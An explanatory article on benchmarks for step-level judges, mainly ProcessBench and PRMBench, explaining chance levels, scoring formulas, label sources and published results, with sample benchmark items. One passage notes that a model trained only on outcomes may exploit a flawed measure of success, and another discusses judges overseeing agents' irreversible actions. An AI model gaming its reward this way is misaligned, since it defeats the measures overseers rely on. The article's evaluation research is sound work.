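# Benchmarks for step-level judges outside mathematics

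## What a step-level judge is and what counts as chance

A step-level judge is a model that scores individual steps of another model's reasoning, or individual actions of an AI agent, rather than only the final result. Reasoning steps come from a chain of thought, the working a language model writes before its answer. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its actions come from a trajectory, the full record of its observations, reasoning and actions in order. Developers trained and tested most step-level judges on mathematics, where a step is usually plainly right or wrong and a program can check the final answer. They also want judges for law, medicine, web browsing and tool use, and a growing number of benchmarks test judges in these areas.

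*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a model's attempt to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution first states that the cosine repeats every 360°, then subtracts 360 from 568 to get 208. Both steps are right. The third step uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two sides have opposite signs. A good judge passes the first two steps and flags the third. The next step is sound algebra on a wrong value, and it leads towards 28 instead of the right answer, 152.

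*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the step to be judged is an agent's action. A user has an agent find the files with "test" in their names, then tells it to copy the images and text files into a backup folder. The agent issues a copy command with full file paths, which would work on most computers. In this environment, however, the copy tool accepts only names inside the current folder, so the correct next action is to change folder first. The judge can't detect the mistake from the command's wording alone and has to check the command against the tool's description and the state of the file system.

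### Process reward models, outcome reward models and critics

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step for correctness or usefulness. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole answer or trajectory. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper that much later work builds on, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained both kinds from the GPT-4 base model. They trained the ORM to predict whether a solution is correct, which in practice meant whether its final answer matches the reference answer. They trained the PRM to predict a label at the end of each step, so a single pass over the solution yields all the step scores.

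A critic model is a general language model prompted to judge steps, with no special training for the task. It can write out its checks before giving a verdict, and Zheng and colleagues say this is why the best critics were better than most PRMs at finding errors. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes "generative" PRMs, which blur the distinction between critics and PRMs by writing a critique of a step before scoring it.

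Ranking whole solutions with a PRM requires combining the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is right if the steps are independent. The alternative is to take the lowest score. Multiplying tends to give longer solutions lower scores. Ten steps at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60 and three such steps to 0.86, while the minimum is 0.95 in both cases.

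### Where the training labels come from

A PRM needs training examples with labelled steps. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For nearly all the solutions, the labellers stopped at the first wrong step, so the dataset has few labels for steps after an error. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer, because the team mostly picked solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their current PRM rated highly. They chose these because each had to contain a step the PRM had misjudged.

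Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled steps automatically in *Math-Shepherd*. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a second model (the "completer") finish it several times, and compared each final answer with the known one. Their hard estimate counts the step as good if at least one completion reaches the correct answer. Their soft estimate is the share of completions that do. If three of eight completions reach it, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. The team used eight completions per step, trained on the hard labels, and labelled about 440,000 solutions this way.

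The procedure estimates whether the completer can still reach the right answer after a step, which is sometimes possible even when the step is wrong. If the completer recovers from a certain mistake one time in ten, that mistake gets a "good" hard label 34% of the time with four completions and 57% with eight. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect. Their hard labels matched hand marking on 86% of 160 sampled steps at four completions, and the match got worse as they added more. The method also needs an answer that a program can check, which a free-text legal opinion does not provide. For agents, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, and developers have to estimate it from how the attempt turns out.

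Neither source of labels is always better. Wang and colleagues found that their automatic labels worked better than PRM800K for picking good solutions by open models. They attributed this to having four times as much data and to PRM800K's solutions coming from a different model, GPT-4. On ProcessBench, where the task is to locate the error, a PRM trained on PRM800K scored well above Math-Shepherd. Both PRMs are math-trained, meaning all their step labels come from math problems.

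### What people want the judges for

One use of a step-level judge is to provide rewards during training. A single reward at the end of a long solution doesn't indicate which step earned it. When Wang and colleagues rewarded Mistral-7B, a small open model, after every step, its accuracy on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when it received one ORM reward per solution.

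Developers also use judges to choose among samples. In Best-of-N, a developer samples N answers or trajectories and keeps the one the judge scores highest. In weighted majority voting, the developer adds up the judge's scores for all samples that share a final answer and takes the answer with the largest sum. If five samples end in 12, 12, 12, 15 and 15, with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8, a plain majority vote returns 12, but the weighted vote returns 15, by 1.7 to 0.8, as does Best-of-N.

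The highest-stakes use of step-level judges is overseeing long tasks whose results are hard to check. Lightman and colleagues argue that step-level feedback is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that humans endorse, whereas a model trained on outcomes alone may learn to exploit a flawed measure of success. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that, unlike a mathematician who can backtrack from an error, an agent often cannot undo deleting a file or sending a mistaken email, so a verdict at the end comes too late. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) observes that human evaluation gets more expensive as reasoning traces lengthen and interactions take more steps, and that evaluators may need a model's help to spot errors in tasks near or beyond expert difficulty.

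*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that the decisive evidence, such as the contents of a file, the result of running some code, or a live web page, may be missing from the trajectory. A judge that reads only the trajectory can't make up for this by reading the steps more skillfully, a problem that doesn't arise with self-contained algebra.

### Chance levels, format by format

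The chance level of a benchmark is the score a judge would get by guessing without reading the content. A related measure, the constant-answer baseline, is the score of a judge that gives everything the same label. Both depend on the format of the test, so a score of 50% can be no better than these baselines on one benchmark and well above them on another.

ProcessBench and PRMBench contain only mathematics. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) made PRMBench by having GPT-4o write errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. The two benchmarks show how judges score in their usual domain and serve as a baseline for the benchmarks in other fields.

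**Choosing between candidates.** *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) distinguishes pointwise scoring, where the judge rates each response separately, from pairwise scoring, where it picks the better of two. Random guessing scores 50% with two candidates and 20% with five. A judge that always picks the first candidate also scores 50% on pairs if the order is shuffled.

In **first-error detection**, the judge names the earliest wrong step or reports that there is none. An 8-step solution therefore has nine possible answers, and a uniform guess is right about 11% of the time, compared with about 17% for a 5-step solution. Average solution length in ProcessBench runs from about 5 steps on the easiest problems to about 9 on the hardest, so the chance level falls as the problems get harder.

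Some blind strategies beat uniform guessing. About 35% of the solutions in ProcessBench have no error, so a judge that always replied "no error" would score 35% under plain accuracy. Zheng and colleagues prevent this by measuring accuracy separately on flawed and flawless solutions and taking the harmonic mean, which is zero if either accuracy is zero. The constant answer then scores 0, while uniform guessing over nine replies still scores 11%. Blind guessing can still do better than that, because first errors cluster in the early steps. Suppose a quarter of them fell on one particular step. A judge that replied "no error" a third of the time and otherwise named that step would be right on 33% of the flawless solutions and 17% of the flawed ones, for a harmonic mean of 22%. Scores in the teens or low twenties on this format are therefore weak evidence that a judge has read the solutions.

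AgentProcessBench asks a judge to label every step +1 for a correct and useful action, 0 for a neutral one or −1 for a harmful one. The label shares that Fan and colleagues publish, weighted by number of steps, come to roughly 63% correct, 5% neutral and 32% harmful. A judge that labelled every step +1 would therefore score about 63%, which is a more suitable baseline than the 33% expected from uniform guessing. This baseline varies between subsets, from about 38% on the hardest research questions to about 77% on one set of tool-calling tasks, so an average that hides the variation can make a judge look competent when it has only favoured +1.

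Many benchmarks report precision, recall and F1 instead of accuracy because their labels are lopsided. Suppose 16 of 100 steps are wrong, close to the proportion in PRMBench, and a judge flags 20 steps, 12 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the judge flags, here 12 of 16, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 67%.

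On the same 100 steps, a judge that never flags anything has an accuracy of 84% and an F1 of zero. One that flags everything has perfect recall, 16% precision and an F1 of 28%, and one that flags steps by coin flip has an F1 of 24%. Song and colleagues therefore measure error detection by F1 on the wrong steps, which they call negative F1. The "F1" in ProcessBench is a different quantity, since it averages two accuracies and does not use precision.

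For whole trajectories, the label is often just success or failure. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed 1,302 attempts by web agents on this and related questions. The blind level for precision is the share of attempts that truly succeeded. If agents succeed in 30 attempts out of 100, a judge that declares success at random will be right in 30% of those declarations, however often it makes them. Precision of 60% would be double the blind level on that set, but would only equal it on a set where agents succeed 60% of the time.

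When a judge is tested by using its scores to weight a majority vote, the chance level is zero gain over the plain vote. A judge that gives every sample the same score reproduces the plain vote, and one that scores at random changes the result only when the vote is close, with no average gain. Wang and colleagues, for example, report 45.4% for the plain vote and 48.1% for the weighted one with the open model DeepSeek-67B on 500 MATH problems. The judge adds only 2.7 points to that score, and the rest comes from the model that wrote the solutions.

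In Best-of-N, chance is the accuracy of picking a sample at random, which equals the average accuracy of a single sample. A plain vote over the samples' answers usually beats this, so a judge can score above chance and still do worse than the vote, which needs no judge.

### How much luck a score contains

A judge that guesses at random on two-way items rarely scores exactly 50%. On n independent items, its score has a standard error of 0.5 divided by the square root of n, and 95% of the time it falls within about two standard errors of 50%. One subset of ToolPRMBench seems to have about 118 items, judging by the fractions that fit its published scores. With 118 items, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so a guesser usually scores between about 41% and 59%, and a score of 57% doesn't show that a judge is better than chance. On all 984 items of the benchmark, the range narrows to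 between 47% and 53%.

The more scores a table reports, the more of them can fall outside their chance bands by luck. Li and colleagues compare 17 models on four subsets, and even if every model were guessing, three or four of the 68 scores would fall outside their bands. A score far below its band, however, suggests that the judge has a real preference for the wrong answers.

The same caution applies to early evidence that step-level judging carries over to other subjects. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on recent exam questions, including 60 in chemistry. On those 60, it picked the correct answer 80.0% of the time, against 71.7% for a majority vote, which is a difference of five questions.

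Benchmarks that label every step have much more sampling uncertainty than their step counts suggest. If the 8,509 labels in AgentProcessBench were independent, the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way. But they come from 1,000 trajectories on 200 tasks, and Fan and colleagues had annotators also mark as wrong every later step that depends on an error, until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. Wrong labels therefore occur in runs, and a judge that misses the start of a run may misjudge every step in it, so the true margin is wider than one point.

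## ProcessBench: finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution

Developers of new step-level judges routinely report a ProcessBench score, so readers can compare judges from different teams and years. ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a solution. Steps are numbered from 0, and the correct reply for a solution without errors is −1. In the cos 568° example, the third step contains the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so the correct reply is 2. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, found the error by trying θ = 30°. Since cos 30° is positive and cos 150° is negative, the identity can't hold. A judge would get no credit for replying 3, the step that carries the wrong value forward, or for noticing only that the final answer was wrong.

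Zheng and colleagues count a step as wrong if it contains a bad calculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept, or a gap such as a missing condition or justification. They ask only for the first such step because the status of later ones is debatable. Suppose a step gives x = 2 where the correct value is 3, and the next step doubles it to get 4. The doubling is correct but the result is wrong, so two careful annotators could label that step differently. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid the ambiguity by labelling prefixes instead of steps. A prefix is everything from the start of the solution up to a given step, and it is wrong if it contains any error, so all prefixes after the first wrong one are wrong too. The labels for a whole solution therefore depend only on where the first error occurs, which is also what judges must find in ProcessBench.

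ProcessBench has 3,400 cases, with 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two contain Olympiad-level problems. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. Models break up their text differently, so Zheng and colleagues had another model divide the solutions into steps of comparable size without changing the wording. Experts then marked the first error. In each of the four sets, half of the solutions end in the right answer.

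### How the score works

The score for each set is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must identify the exact step that first goes wrong, and its accuracy on flawless ones. A judge that passes 90% of the flawless solutions but locates only 20% of the errors gets 2 × 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 33%. An ordinary average would give it 55%. The overall score is the plain average of the four sets' scores, so the 400 grade-school cases count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH.

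Some small general models have the one-sided biases that this score penalises. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 99.1% of the flawless solutions but located only 2.1% of the errors, for a score of 4.1. Llama-3.1-8B located 32.4% of the errors but passed only 1.5% of the flawless solutions, for a score of 2.8. Uniform guessing would score about 11.

A PRM's output is the first step whose score falls below a threshold, so a badly chosen threshold could make a good PRM look bad. Zheng and colleagues tested for this in two PRMs from the company Skywork, whose threshold they had chosen using GSM8K. Choosing the best threshold for each problem set separately raised the larger PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B, only from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench.

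### The first results

These are some of the scores that Zheng and colleagues published in 2024. The first three judges are PRMs and the others are critic models.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
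| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Skywork-PRM-7B's score fell by 50 points between grade-school and Olympiad problems. Its 21.0 on Omni-MATH is about what a judge could get without reading the solution, by favouring one early step, and Math-Shepherd's scores on the two hardest sets are only slightly better. On OlympiadBench, both PRMs located few of the errors (15% for Math-Shepherd and 18% for Skywork-PRM-7B), but Math-Shepherd accepted 71% of the flawless solutions while Skywork-PRM-7B accepted only 32%.

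Every judge did worse on harder problems. Some of the drop is expected, since longer solutions offer more places to go wrong, but o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, lost only 11 points from GSM8K to Omni-MATH. Math-trained PRMs therefore failed to transfer from the kinds of problem they had trained on to harder ones, even within mathematics. The PRM trained on PRM800K is a partial exception, because it kept about two thirds of its GSM8K score on Omni-MATH even though its human labels cover only MATH problems.

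The ranking of the critics depends partly on how many attempts each had. Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight replies from each open model, but used only one reply each from GPT-4o and o1-mini. With a single reply, QwQ-32B-Preview averages 49.1 instead of 71.5, which puts it behind GPT-4o.

### Wrong steps behind right answers

The annotators also found that many solutions with the right final answer contain a wrong step. In the Omni-MATH set, 259 of the 500 solutions with right answers (51.8%) had one. The share was 32.2% in OlympiadBench, 18.8% in MATH and 3.5% in GSM8K, and it rose with difficulty for every generator. These rates come from open models of 2024 and a strict definition of error that includes missing justifications, so they are not estimates for current models. About a third of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions (259 of 759) reach the right answer, and a judge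 that checked only the answer would pass them.

Labelling by completion, as in Math-Shepherd, can give a wrong step a good label when the completer still reaches the right answer. Such mislabelling should be more common on harder problems. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained PRMs on data labelled in different ways and tested them on ProcessBench.

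| Source of the step labels | Solutions | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Completions, new data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A language model's verdicts, same new data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. Labels from completions gave better results on GSM8K, where few solutions with right answers contain a wrong step, and much worse results on Omni-MATH, where half do. One would expect this pattern if hidden errors were corrupting the labels, but it isn't proof, because a completer is also less reliable on hard problems for other reasons, such as failing to finish a solution that was correct so far. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which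 both methods gave the same error location. A PRM trained on this subset, about 40% of the data, performed about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels.

Best-of-N gave a different ranking. When the PRMs chose among eight solutions, the one trained on the new completion labels did best, with 65.9% right answers across seven mathematics benchmarks. The one trained on human labels is better at finding errors but scored 64.9%. A plain majority vote did better than either, at 66.2%. Best-of-N gives full credit for a right answer reached through a wrong step, so it can favour a PRM that overlooks such steps.

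Later work supports this to varying degrees. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on machine-generated pseudo-labels scored very low on ProcessBench, and a PRM trained on large-scale step labels scored highest. Jia and colleagues train a PRM from final answers alone, on the principle that a solution is correct only if every step is correct. They count a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, but on Omni-MATH about half of the solutions with correct answers contain a wrong step. Their training problems are closer to GSM8K and MATH, where this mismatch is smaller.

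A known answer can also mislead a judge that reads the steps. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025) used a language model to label its training data. It reports that when the model could see the reference answer, it passed flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and failed sound steps in solutions that did not. A PRM trained on labels from a majority vote over 16 checks without the answer scored 67.5, against 66.4 for one trained on labels made with the answer in view, a difference small enough to be chance. *OPV* (Wu, Kong et al., 2025) tested judges on ProcessBench with and without the reference answer in the prompt. Seeing the answer lowered the accuracy of one open 32-billion-parameter model from 75.8% to 64.7%. Several stronger models lost about a point, and one gained two.

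### Whether it still separates strong judges

Trained PRMs improved quickly after the first results and then levelled off, and progress since early 2025 has mostly meant getting similar scores from smaller models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, scores 78.3. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports 76.0 for a PRM a tenth of that size. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.3 for a 4-billion-parameter judge and 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter one. The GPRM judges see the verdicts on earlier steps and the text of later ones, because a step that looks like a mistake sometimes turns out to be useful later in the solution.

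General models do somewhat better. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that applies the same task to science and logic, also reports ProcessBench scores for a range of judges. With extended reasoning, Google's Gemini-3.8-flash scored 84.4, the open model DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 81.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 80.1. Without it, GPT-5.5 scored 72.7, below the best PRMs. Reasoning helped the small Qwen3-4B even more, raising its score from 54.1 to 73.6. That is close to the score of the same-sized PRM from the GPRM work, though Qwen3-4B had no special training as a judge.

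None of these scores reaches the 87.9 that o1-mini got in 2024, although models have become far better at mathematics since then. Part of the explanation may be that good mathematicians don't always agree with the annotators about where a solution first goes wrong. Wu and colleagues scored judges by three standards: naming the exact step, coming within one step of it, and only saying correctly whether the solution contains an error. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, with a majority vote over eight replies and no reference answer, was right on 84.7% of the solutions by the first standard, 90.4% by the second and 96.2% by the third. Over a third of its failures by the first standard were off by a single step. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the labels may be wrong, especially on Olympiad problems, so an unknown part of the remaining gap to 100 could be due to labeling errors.

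If the cases are independent, a score in the eighties has a margin of error of a little over plus or minus one point. ProcessBench is therefore still precise enough to separate Gemini-3.8-flash from GPT-5.5, and either of them from a typical PRM, but not to rank GPT-5.5 against DeepSeek-v3.2. Wu and colleagues describe the benchmark as saturated for the easier question of whether a solution contains an error. They attribute this to the solutions coming from models that did not reason at length and so made more elementary mistakes than newer models do.

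Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *Hard2Verify*, a harder version of the test. They collected 80 problems from recent Olympiads and other competitions, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them, and employed mathematicians to label all 1,860 steps of the 200 solutions they kept. Most of the problems are open-ended, typically asking for a proof, so a judge can't rely on having seen the answer in training. By contrast, about 90% of ProcessBench problems have a single definite answer.

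On the same first-error task with the same scoring, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B falls from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model, falls from 61.2 to 16.4. The strongest judges' scores spread out again, with GPT-5 at 69.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 39.3. With only 200 solutions, the margin of error is several points, but these gaps are much larger. Some of the drop may reflect stricter marking, since a step that relies on an insufficiently justified claim counts as wrong. Pandit and colleagues attribute most of the weak judges' trouble to their marking nearly every step as correct.

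## PRMBench: detecting different kinds of error in mathematical steps

PRMBench has a label for every step, and each of its flawed solutions contains one chosen kind of error, so a judge gets a separate score for each kind. A ProcessBench score shows only how often a judge finds the first wrong step. Two judges could each find 60% of the errors even if one overlooked every missing premise and the other overlooked every arithmetic slip. ProcessBench also leaves out steps that are true but unnecessary, and everything after the first mistake.

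Song and colleagues group PRMBench's nine categories under three dimensions. Simplicity concerns steps that add nothing, soundness concerns false steps, and sensitivity concerns details that are easy to overlook.

| Dimension | Category | What the judge must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | Catch an unnecessary step | A currency conversion works out 1.50/1200 = 0.00125, then works it out again |
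| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | Catch reasoning that loops back to its start | To find x³ − 2x + 1, a solution assumes the value is 2 and uses that to confirm it is 2 |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | Catch a claim that contradicts the facts | The conversion adds a 10% transaction fee that isn't in the problem |
| Soundness | Step consistency | Catch a contradiction between steps | One step uses x² = x + 1 and a later one uses x² = x − 1 |
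| Soundness | Domain consistency | Catch a rule that holds elsewhere but not here | A solution replaces x³ with the cube root of x |
| Soundness | Confidence invariance | Catch a confident false statement | A solution reaches the right figure, $1,250, then "corrects" it to $12,500 |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | Notice a missing condition | A solution to (√(x − 3))² = 5 forgets that x must be at least 3 and accepts x = −2 |
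| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | Catch a plausible statement with a subtle flaw | A proof applies the mean value theorem, which holds for ordinary functions, to a three-dimensional vector function |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | Accept different correct solutions | Two solutions find the price of a pencil, one in dollars and one in cents |

### How the errors get into the solutions

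Song and colleagues used GPT-4o to plant faults in correct PRM800K solutions. They gave it each problem, its answer, the steps and a description of the fault. GPT-4o could change steps, insert new ones or alter the question, and it had to list the steps that were now wrong and explain why. For multi-solution consistency, which needs no errors, the team had QwQ-32B-Preview write new solutions and kept the correct ones. They discarded badly structured output, and volunteers checked a tenth of the samples.

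PRMBench contains 6,216 samples with 83,456 step labels. Each of the eight fault categories has about 750 samples, and multi-solution consistency has 165. Samples average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong.

### PRMScore and its chance level

PRMScore is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for finding correct steps:

PRMScore = ½ × F1 (wrong steps) + ½ × F1 (correct steps)

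GPT-4o, for example, has an F1 of 46.7 on wrong steps and 86.9 on correct ones, which average to a PRMScore of 66.8. Using either F1 alone would favour a judge that leans towards one verdict. A judge that never flags a step has an F1 of about 91 on correct steps but zero on wrong ones, so its PRMScore is only about 46. One that flags every step scores about 14.

Song and colleagues give random guessing a score of 50.0 and list it as right on half of the correct steps and half of the wrong ones. Under the formula, a guesser with those accuracies would score only about 43, because 84% of the steps are correct. The highest expected score for random flagging is 50, reached by flagging 16% of steps, which matches the true share of errors, so 50 is still a sensible reference point.

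A judge that scores below 50 may still distinguish wrong steps from correct ones to some extent. Math-Shepherd scores 47.0, mainly because it flags nearly half of the correct steps, but it flags wrong steps more often, at 61%.

### Results by model and category

The table shows PRMScores for selected judges, overall and in four categories, followed by the percentages of correct steps each judge passed and wrong steps it flagged. The first four judges are PRMs and the next two are critic models.

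| Judge | Overall | Redundancy | Circular logic | Missing premise | Confident falsehood | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 47.0 | 44.0 | 50.3 | 47.2 | 47.7 | 51.5 | 61.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 54.2 | 46.4 | 48.9 | 49.0 | 66.2 | 95.0 | 13.0 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 50.1 | 55.7 | 66.0 | 95.5 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 60.3 | 78.6 | 93.8 | 38.7 |
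| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 71.1 | 82.9 | 58.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 68.8 | 68.5 | 63.8 | 60.3 | 71.8 | 89.0 | 49.8 |
| Human volunteers | 83.8 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 86.1 | – | – |

The 14 PRMs average 57.7, seven open critic models average 56.8, and four proprietary critics average 67.6. Special training as a judge therefore gave no clear advantage, although the best PRM scored within a point of the best critics. The volunteers, who judged a subset of 450 samples, scored well above every model. None of these models is newer than early 2025, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

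PRMs did worst on redundancy, averaging 50.5, about the same as random flagging. They were only slightly better on circular logic (52.9) and missing premises (54.4). Among the fault categories, they did best on confident false statements, at 64.2.

The redundancy result depends partly on whether a redundant step counts as an error. Redundant steps are usually true, and PRM800K's labellers could mark them as neutral. Developers often count neutral steps as correct when they train a PRM, so a PRM that accepts redundant steps is behaving as it was trained to. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B flagged only 3.5% of the redundant steps. ReasonEval-7B, which scores redundancy separately, did best among the PRMs.

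In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) labelled neutral steps as free of error but not the best choice. One of their PRMs, trained on PRM800K alone, scored 58.9 on redundancy. A PRM with the same base model and dataset, but with neutral steps labelled as correct, scored 48.6. The two PRMs differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that labelling choices cause some of the weakness on redundancy.

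Low detection rates are harder to excuse for missing premises, because a solution that omits a necessary condition is wrong by any standard. To catch these errors, a judge has to notice what the solution leaves out. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged 24% of the wrong steps in this category and GPT-4o flagged 35%.

Most PRMs also lean towards calling steps correct. On average, they passed 82% of the correct steps but flagged only 36% of the wrong ones. The proprietary critics have a milder bias, while Math-Shepherd leans towards calling steps wrong. PRMScore is quite sensitive to this bias. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B scores seven points above Math-Shepherd despite missing 87% of the wrong steps. Song and colleagues report a score of 65.1 for Skywork-PRM-7B in one place and 36.2 in another. The model passed just 30% of correct steps in the lower-scoring result, so a different flagging threshold most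 likely explains the discrepancy.

The same bias inflates scores on the sensitivity dimension. Its third category, multi-solution consistency, contains no wrong steps, so a judge that passes every step scores 100 on it. The published sensitivity average for PRMs is 69.7, but their average on the two categories that contain errors is only 57.0, below their 60.0 on soundness.

PRMScore is a poor guide to Best-of-N performance. When seven PRMs each chose among eight solutions to MATH and OlympiadBench problems, their ranking had almost no relation to their PRMScores (rank correlation −0.05). Math-Shepherd picked a right answer slightly more often than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, at 74.3% against 73.4%. But all seven were within 2.4 points of each other, so small differences could change the ranking. Across 13 PRMs and four benchmarks, the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.28.

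### The same test in science

Song and colleagues used a similar procedure to build PRMBENCH-STEM, which has about 5,500 samples from biology, chemistry and physics. They conclude that PRMs do worse on these samples than in mathematics, as the average score falls from 57.7 to about 55. The drop may partly reflect the higher share of wrong steps, which is more than a third in the science samples and 16% in PRMBench. This difference alone lowers the score of a judge that never flags a step from about 46 to 39.

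The average also combines gains and losses. Eight of the 13 PRMs scored at least slightly higher in biology than in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B rose from 68.2 to 73.7, while RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, which rarely flags a step, fell from 54.2 to 47.0. Moving to science therefore did not cause a widespread large drop in scores on planted errors.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

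Song and colleagues begin their case for planting errors with a solution by OpenAI's o1 in which one step is redundant and another contradicts an earlier step. Models make these kinds of mistake unprompted, but planting errors provides enough examples to score each kind separately. The team argues that it also keeps difficulty consistent across categories. The volunteers who checked samples also had to confirm that each altered solution looked realistic.

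Some of the published examples seem to fall short of that standard. In the step-consistency example, the planted step begins with the word "Incorrectly". Another altered solution ends with the remark that "the mistake didn't change the value of x". A model that had made an unintentional mistake would be unlikely to write either, and a judge could flag such steps without checking any algebra. The domain-consistency example has a different problem, since replacing x³ with the cube root of x is wrong almost everywhere, not just in this domain.

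GPT-4o scores slightly above Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBench (66.8 to 65.5) but well below it on the natural errors of ProcessBench (61.9 to 73.5). This seems to be mainly because the benchmarks count different things as errors, though GPT-4o might also find the errors it planted in PRMBench easier to spot. The two models are level on PRMBench's soundness category, at about 71, and GPT-4o's lead comes mostly from redundancy, circular logic and missing premises.

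Medicine provides better evidence for planting errors. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts PRMBench's categories to clinical reasoning and adds new ones, such as the removal of a safety check. In one example, the altered reasoning includes an invented blood-test result but still reaches the right diagnosis. Language models planted the errors and physicians reviewed them. A PRM trained on these errors beat six of nine math-trained PRMs on ProcessBench without further training, so what it learned from planted errors carried over to natural ones. The math-trained PRMs transferred poorly to medicine, missing most of the clinical errors.

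GPT-5.4 did best of the 20 critic models on MedPRMBench, with a PRMScore of 75.4. Redundancy and deception were the hardest categories for the leading critics. The specially trained PRM scored 86.6 but still missed nearly half of the missing-prerequisite errors.

### Sorting errors by reasoning pattern

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, also had GPT-4o plant errors in correct mathematical solutions, but they sorted the 2,995 flawed solutions by the purpose of the faulty step. A step might restate the problem, break it into parts, gather relevant facts, deduce something, check earlier work or combine results. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 68.0, below all five critics, which ranged from 70.8 for GPT-4o to 75.7 for o3-mini. Redundant steps were again especially hard to catch. Nearly all judges did worse on the first three patterns than on the last three. Li and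 colleagues attribute this to training data dominated by deduction, but the position of the errors could be responsible instead. On average, the first error comes at step 3 when the fault is in breaking up the problem and at step 7 when it is in combining results. Song and colleagues found that PRMs catch late errors more often than early ones.

### Scores from 2026

The GPRM judges from Zhang and colleagues have the highest recent PRMBench scores, at 73.9 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 74.6 for the 14-billion one. The smaller judge scored 68.2 on redundancy, 19 points above Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Access to the later steps may help, since a step that no later step uses is more likely to be redundant. GPRM's training also resembles the test because it includes solutions with deliberately injected errors. The 4-billion-parameter judge is five points ahead of o1-mini on PRMBench but almost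 14 behind it on ProcessBench.

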